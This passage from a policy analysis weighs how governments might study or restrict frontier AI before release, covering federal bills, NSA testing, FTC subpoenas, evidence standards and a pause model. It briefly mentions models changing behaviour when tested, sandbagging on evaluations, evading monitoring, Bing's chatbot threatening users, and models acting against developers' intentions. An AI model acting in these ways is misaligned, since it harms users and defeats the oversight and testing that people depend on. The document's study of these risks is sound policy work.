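### A sandbox, mandatory tests and a ban

Three other federal proposals show how far apart legislators are. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will expire.

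| Bill | Before release | Evidence it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (Cruz, September 2025) | No new requirement, and firms could ask agencies to relax existing rules | Annual report to Congress on rules waived or changed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, September 2025) | Developers would have to take part in federal testing | Test results, and a plan for permanent oversight |
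| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, September 2026) | Superintelligent AI and its listed "precursors" would be illegal | None needed for the ban to apply |

Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules that hold back their AI products, renewable up to four times for a total of ten years. Since no federal rule requires approval of a frontier model, the bill would matter mostly for AI in regulated fields, such as medicine and finance. An annual report on the program is meant to help Congress identify exemptions worth making permanent. Like the drone study of 2016, it is framed as if the rules are too strict. A more balanced report would also compare the harm to customers with and without the exemptions.

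The bill by Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closest to requiring study before release. The Department of Energy would test the most advanced systems, and a developer that refused to take part or withheld anything the department requested could not release its system. Violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A developer that took part and did badly could still release its system, because the bill sets no pass mark. The findings would be advisory, and the department would use them to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year.

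The testing program, and with it the only condition on release, would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill by Sanders and Casar would impose its restrictions without first requiring a study. According to a November 2026 article in the magazine *Reason*, it would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objects that the bill's list of precursor traits is broad enough to criminalize systems people already use. Supporters can answer that studying superintelligence after its release might be too late. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

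### Government tests by agreement

While Congress has argued, the executive branch has tested models with the companies' consent. By June 2026, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for federal review, and the White House was urging Meta to join them (Hale 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, also from June, set up a more formal process for hacking ability. It has three steps:

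1. National security agencies develop a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks the developer for access to such a model for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it.

A developer can decline, and the order does not let the government block a model that does alarmingly well. The 30 days give agencies and infrastructure companies time to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit. That is useful even if the release goes ahead, but the order does not create a comparable test for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

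The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, which leaves nobody outside the agencies able to catch an error. The article proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments, because these centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. It also calls for published criteria for choosing the trusted partners. The extra check would take time, which matters because the period of access is at most 30 days.

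The administration finalized the tests in August 2026 but had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and a hacker could learn from them. It has less reason to withhold basic facts that legislators need to judge whether the program works, such as how many models it has tested and whether any developer changed a model as a result.

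Britain's AI Security Institute, founded by the government in 2023, also tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It is a research body and cannot block a release, but developers can choose to fix the weaknesses it finds. The arrangement gives government experts early access that few regulators had in the earlier cases, though they could lose it if developers saw the institute as a threat.

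In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the approach as self-regulatory. An audit could embarrass a company that falls short of the pledge, but only if someone publishes the audit.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

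The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to provide evidence. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News, the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

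The FTC used a general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so Congress did not have to order a study or pass an AI law. The agency can ask for internal records that a company would leave out of a transparency report and question the people who wrote them. It can also demand documents about an incident that falls below the states' threshold of death, injury or catastrophe.

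But the inquiry is a search for violations, a narrower task than measuring how safe frontier models are. A company could sell a dangerous model without breaking rules against deception if it described the model accurately, though the FTC might still argue that the sale was unfair. The agency also generally keeps what it collects confidential, so legislators and researchers may learn little unless it brings a case or publishes a report.

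A subpoena does not stop a company from releasing models. If the FTC finds a violation, it can negotiate a settlement or try to prove its case and obtain an order that changes how the company operates. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Any such changes would come after the models were in use.

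## Do the lessons carry over to frontier AI?

In most of the earlier cases, someone could still limit the technology after discovering a mistake. California suspended Cruise's permits, the FDA narrowed its approval of Elevidys, and two treatments left the Japanese market when their makers could not confirm a benefit. AI companies can withdraw some models as easily, but not others. Frontier AI also changes faster than cars or gene therapies, and the accidents that worry experts most would be far larger.

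### Which models a company can withdraw

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet. The developer can switch it off within hours, block certain users or add a safeguard for everyone at once. By Collingridge's standard of corrigibility, a hosted model is a better candidate than a robotaxi fleet for being deployed first and studied later.

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone can copy the files, run the model privately and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some specialized biology tools have already been released openly. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the expert report of that name, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open-source, so about one in seven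 of the best tools is both. Only 3% of 375 biological tools have any safeguards.

Supporters of open weights argue that publication lets universities and small companies study and adapt a model without its developer's permission. They can also argue that secrecy only delays access if competitors will soon publish something similar. These are good arguments for releasing models whose worst misuse would do modest harm, but they are weaker for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because nobody can undo the release if a later study finds the danger.

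Deploying a hosted model is not completely reversible either. Switching it off does not repair the computer systems it has helped someone break into, and a thief who steals the weights can keep using them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). People can also withdraw a model only while they still control it, and they would lose that control in the worst accidents.

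### A two-year study of a technology that changes in months

If a government had ordered a two-year study of OpenAI's GPT-4o when the model came out in May 2024, the report would have been due in May 2026. OpenAI released a much stronger model, o3, in April 2025, less than halfway through that period. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a score of 127 and o3 a score of 149 on a general capability index. The research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

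Prices can change during a study too. Suppose the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 when a two-year study begins costs about $77 a year later and $6 when the study ends. Researchers might correctly find that a certain kind of fraud is too expensive for most criminals, but that might no longer be true by the time they publish.

This is a strong argument against a single long study, but some findings will still hold after the models studied have been replaced. If students who let a chatbot write their essays learn less, a newer chatbot will probably have a similar effect. Harms to learning, employment or mental health may also take years to appear. Legislators could therefore order brief tests of each new model, continuous reporting on how people use it, and slower studies of its effects on people.

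Fixed deadlines are a separate problem, because nobody knows how fast AI will improve. According to the law firm Wiggin, the *International AI Safety Report* considers it plausible that progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. A law could require a new study every year or two, and also whenever a model passes a certain level of capability.

### What a clean record shows about rare disasters

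A record without catastrophes can prove little about a technology's safety, as the method that Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars shows. Statisticians call this method the rule of three. If no events occur in n trials, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The shortcut is inaccurate for small n, so the first three rows of this table give the rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 5%.

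| Clean record | Highest rate the record leaves plausible |
|---|---|
| 9 flights of the space shuttle Challenger | 28% per flight |
| 24 flights of the whole shuttle fleet | 12% per flight |
| 4 years since ChatGPT's release | 53% per year |
| 300 years | 1% per year |
| 1 billion conversations | 3 per billion conversations |

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth, which killed the crew in 1986. The whole shuttle fleet's record would have been only slightly more reassuring.

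Counting a billion harmless conversations instead of four years may not make the evidence much better, because up to three disasters would still be plausible in the next billion conversations. That would be acceptable if a disaster meant a rude answer, but not if it meant a pandemic. The calculation also assumes that every conversation carries the same risk. Each new model is different, so the record of older and weaker models may be poor evidence of its risk.

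A clean record does not show that the risk is high, either. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of disaster from very advanced AI is "not meaningful" because there is no past data to calibrate the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on speculative estimates. They are right about calibration, but the lack of data equally undermines a confident estimate that the risk is negligible.

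Regulators can learn more from near misses, from tests that try to provoke a failure, and from analyzing each step that would lead to a disaster. NASA assesses new spacecraft this way. AI adds a difficulty that rocket engines don't have. Models can alter their behavior to suit the context, which makes safety testing harder, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

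### How much evidence a rule should need

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), part of a series commissioned by countries at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. The report is an advisory study, so no country has to change its laws in response. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems are improving rapidly but evidence on their risks is "slow to emerge" (quoted in the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2026). Governments that wait for conclusive evidence may act too late, and those that act early may choose the wrong rules (One Giant Leap, *The AI evidence dilemma*).

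In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should adopt "highly committal" rules only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. Their recommendations included research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do without it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also called for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, that year.

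Casper and colleagues replied in 2025 that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. They gave several reasons:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
- **Researchers study what they can measure.** They can easily detect a model that insults an ethnic group, but not one that subtly associates the group with bad traits.
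- **Industry pays for much of the research.** A large majority of academic computer scientists in one study had received money from big technology companies or worked for them.
- **Demands for more evidence have delayed rules before.** Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and the industry was disputing strong evidence. Evidence that AI could cause mass deaths is much thinner, so someone can sincerely ask for more. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of Bommasani's group, including a vice president of Meta, had company ties that their article did not disclose. That is a good reason to read the article skeptically, but it does not refute the argument.

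Bommasani and colleagues answer that policy can be built to produce evidence as well as respond to it. In a 2024 article, they had already called for a registry, outside testing, monitoring and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues object that the article gave regulators no particular role in them. The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do first. A rule that makes companies disclose test results imposes little burden, and legislators can easily repeal it, so it needs only modest evidence of danger. A ban or a long pause imposes a greater burden and needs stronger evidence. Even a burdensome rule can be justified when the possible harm is extreme and irreversible, but the two sides still disagree about such cases.

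### What outside researchers can see

Casper and colleagues write that before 2020, developers generally published the code, models and methods behind leading AI systems. Since then, developers have disclosed much less. What outsiders can learn depends on the kind of access they have.

| Access | What researchers can study | What they still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot or paid interface | Answers to their own questions | The model's inner workings, and what other people do with it |
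| Published weights | The inner workings, and what happens when someone removes the safeguards | What other people do with it |
| Usage records | How often people ask for dangerous help, and how often they get it | Use of copies outside the company's systems |
| Developer's internal tests and incident records | Dangers that appear before release | Effects on the public |

Publishing a model's weights gives researchers the best view of it, but the model can't then be recalled, and publishing produces no record of how people use it. For dangerous models, a better compromise is to let approved researchers examine the weights inside the developer's systems or at a secure government site.

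Usage records serve the same purpose for AI models as mileage does for self-driving cars. If a company reports 50 cases in which its model helped someone write harmful software, researchers need to know how many people asked and how many the model refused. Chatbot conversations can reveal medical problems, legal disputes and business plans, so companies have good reason not to hand over the full text. They could instead run a researcher's analysis on their own computers and release only the totals, with an auditor checking a sample.

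Limited access to models already weakens research on how to regulate AI. For example, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested a proposed limit on AI using models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov does not know how well the result applies to the leading closed models, which the limit is meant for.

### When it pays to learn first

A pause for research helps only if people learn enough during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out how much is enough. Safety research in Gan's model makes AI less dangerous, though nobody knows how well the research works, whereas learning in the models by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman reveals whether a technology is dangerous.

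A regulator promises to cap the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI. It also promises that regulation will not delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months, so that a foreign rival cannot overtake.

Gan illustrates this with judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Whether both promises are possible depends on four steps of arithmetic:

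1. Without safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research must therefore cut the risk in half about 5.8 times.
3. With all of the company's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.
4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months. If research is less than about 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

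Step 4 gives a minimum, because a company that spends everything on safety cannot also develop the final model. Gan then examines a policy that does both, in which the company spends a year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule, one year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the original schedule needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the company can use the rest for more safety research.

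Learning first in this way keeps both promises under two conditions. The starting model must already be below the ceiling, because the company has not yet learned anything. The year of research and the research during later development must also keep every later model below the ceiling, even at the lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out. In Gan's scenario, this requires research to be at least 69% as productive as assumed.

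| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then use all spare computing power for safety | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% |
| Same | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide spare computing power between safety and customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

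Gan also asks when a pause should begin. If development afterwards follows the same path as before, the benefit of a short pause per month is

mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total risk still ahead, and w is the monthly risk of keeping the current model in use. At the start, with the usual amount of safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A one-month pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The benefit falls as development continues and becomes negative after almost 16 months. By then the current model is already dangerous, and there is little future risk left to reduce.

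Starting a pause later can still be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and earlier lessons lose their value. In one version, where research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is just after month nine. But the pause must begin before the risk passes the ceiling, or the regulator will already have broken a promise.

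If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make matters worse, because people spend longer exposed to each dangerous model. In the scenario, limiting the computing power for capability research would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

The exact figures deserve little confidence. They are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk are 5% to 10%. The more useful result is that a regulator must know how productive safety research is before promising both a strict ceiling and a short delay. Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan also assumes that assessors can measure the monthly risk, which is much harder than counting customers or miles.

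### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

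This is authorization in stages, except that companies themselves would agree on the stages. Downes (2026), who writes about learning technology, commented under the same title that it was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". The criticism is fair as long as the limits have no numbers and nobody enforces them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further in September. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

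Pachocki has also suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to the word (strictly, the piece of a word) that comes next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is the average of −ln(probability). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

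Lorica notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an essay in which Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures even though they helped competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but opposed relying on loss alone. He raised three objections, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

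The most important is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives feedback.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

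Kaplan's next objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same point with an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly.

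Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the leading closed models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. It could slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into the methods it doesn't cover.

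Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual dangers, but companies would find them harder to standardize. Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project think a perplexity limit would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development. It could still be useful as one of several limits, because a company that got around one would still face the others.

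### Four designs for a binding study

A law could let companies keep selling their existing models during a study but stop them from releasing more capable ones if the study is late. This is milder than Japan's expiring approvals for medical treatments, because customers would keep the services they rely on. The possibility of a pause would also give companies a reason to supply data promptly. But a government department can cause the delay, as happened in Washington, D.C., and legislators who oppose a technology could refuse to fund the study. The law should therefore fund the study in advance and extend the pause only if a company has withheld data or the study has found a serious danger.

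Timing matters for frontier AI too. In Gan's scenario, companies keep acquiring computing power during a pause and develop models faster afterwards. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, but one that begins after about month 13 raises it. A default rule that takes effect only when models are already very dangerous may come too late.

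Staged release works best if the irreversible steps come last. A developer could begin with a small group of testers, then serve the public from its own computers, and publish the weights only after a period of wide use. The law would have to specify the test a model must pass at each stage. Staged release would do less to prevent dangers inside the company, such as theft or a model that helps design its own successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore. Two weeks is long enough to find frequent failures but not rare ones.

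Independent studies need more money than most mandated reports receive. The reports GAO surveyed in 1981 cost about $20,000 each, which would not pay for a serious investigation of a frontier model. A fee on large developers could fund the studies, provided a public body chose the researchers. If companies chose the researchers, the studies would have the conflicts of interest that Casper and colleagues describe.

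Compulsory access to data is the most useful of the four designs because the others depend on it. An independent team without usage records can do little more than Florida's motor vehicle department did, and a regulator cannot enforce a cap on something it cannot observe. Compulsory access also doesn't delay any releases and is easy to repeal. Its main drawbacks are the staff time it takes and the risk of leaks, which secure facilities can reduce.

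### Lost benefits, foreign rivals and poor measures

Pausing AI would delay whatever good it does. OpenAI credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments and strengthening defenses against hackers. In Gan's scenario, the policy of learning for a full year cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8% or less, but it leaves customers with no service for 30 months. If the risk is much lower than the AI Futures Project thinks, most of that loss would bring no benefit.

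Policies that sacrifice less may achieve part of the reduction. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while capability research continues at full speed and new models arrive on time. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

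That would also help with foreign competition, which is the strongest practical objection to a long pause. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A country that halted development for a two-year study would therefore lose the lead, perhaps to one with weaker safeguards. The objection applies much less to data access or brief tests, which need not slow development.

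An international agreement could remove part of the conflict. Altman and Pachocki have proposed an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. But each country would need a way to check that the others were complying. Gan notes that outsiders can detect large amounts of computing power but have a harder time telling safety research from capability research.

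Companies' political spending is another reason to doubt that voluntary limits will become law. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's earlier ideas on audits and incident reports. But he also pointed to OpenAI executives' role in a political action committee that lobbies for policies the AI industry favors. Brockman, who signed the November proposal, has been a leading donor to the committee.

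Poor measures can also make a binding study worse than an advisory one. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found that many tests of whether a model was harmless mostly measured how capable it was. If a law had made such a test the condition for release, companies could have passed it by building more capable models.
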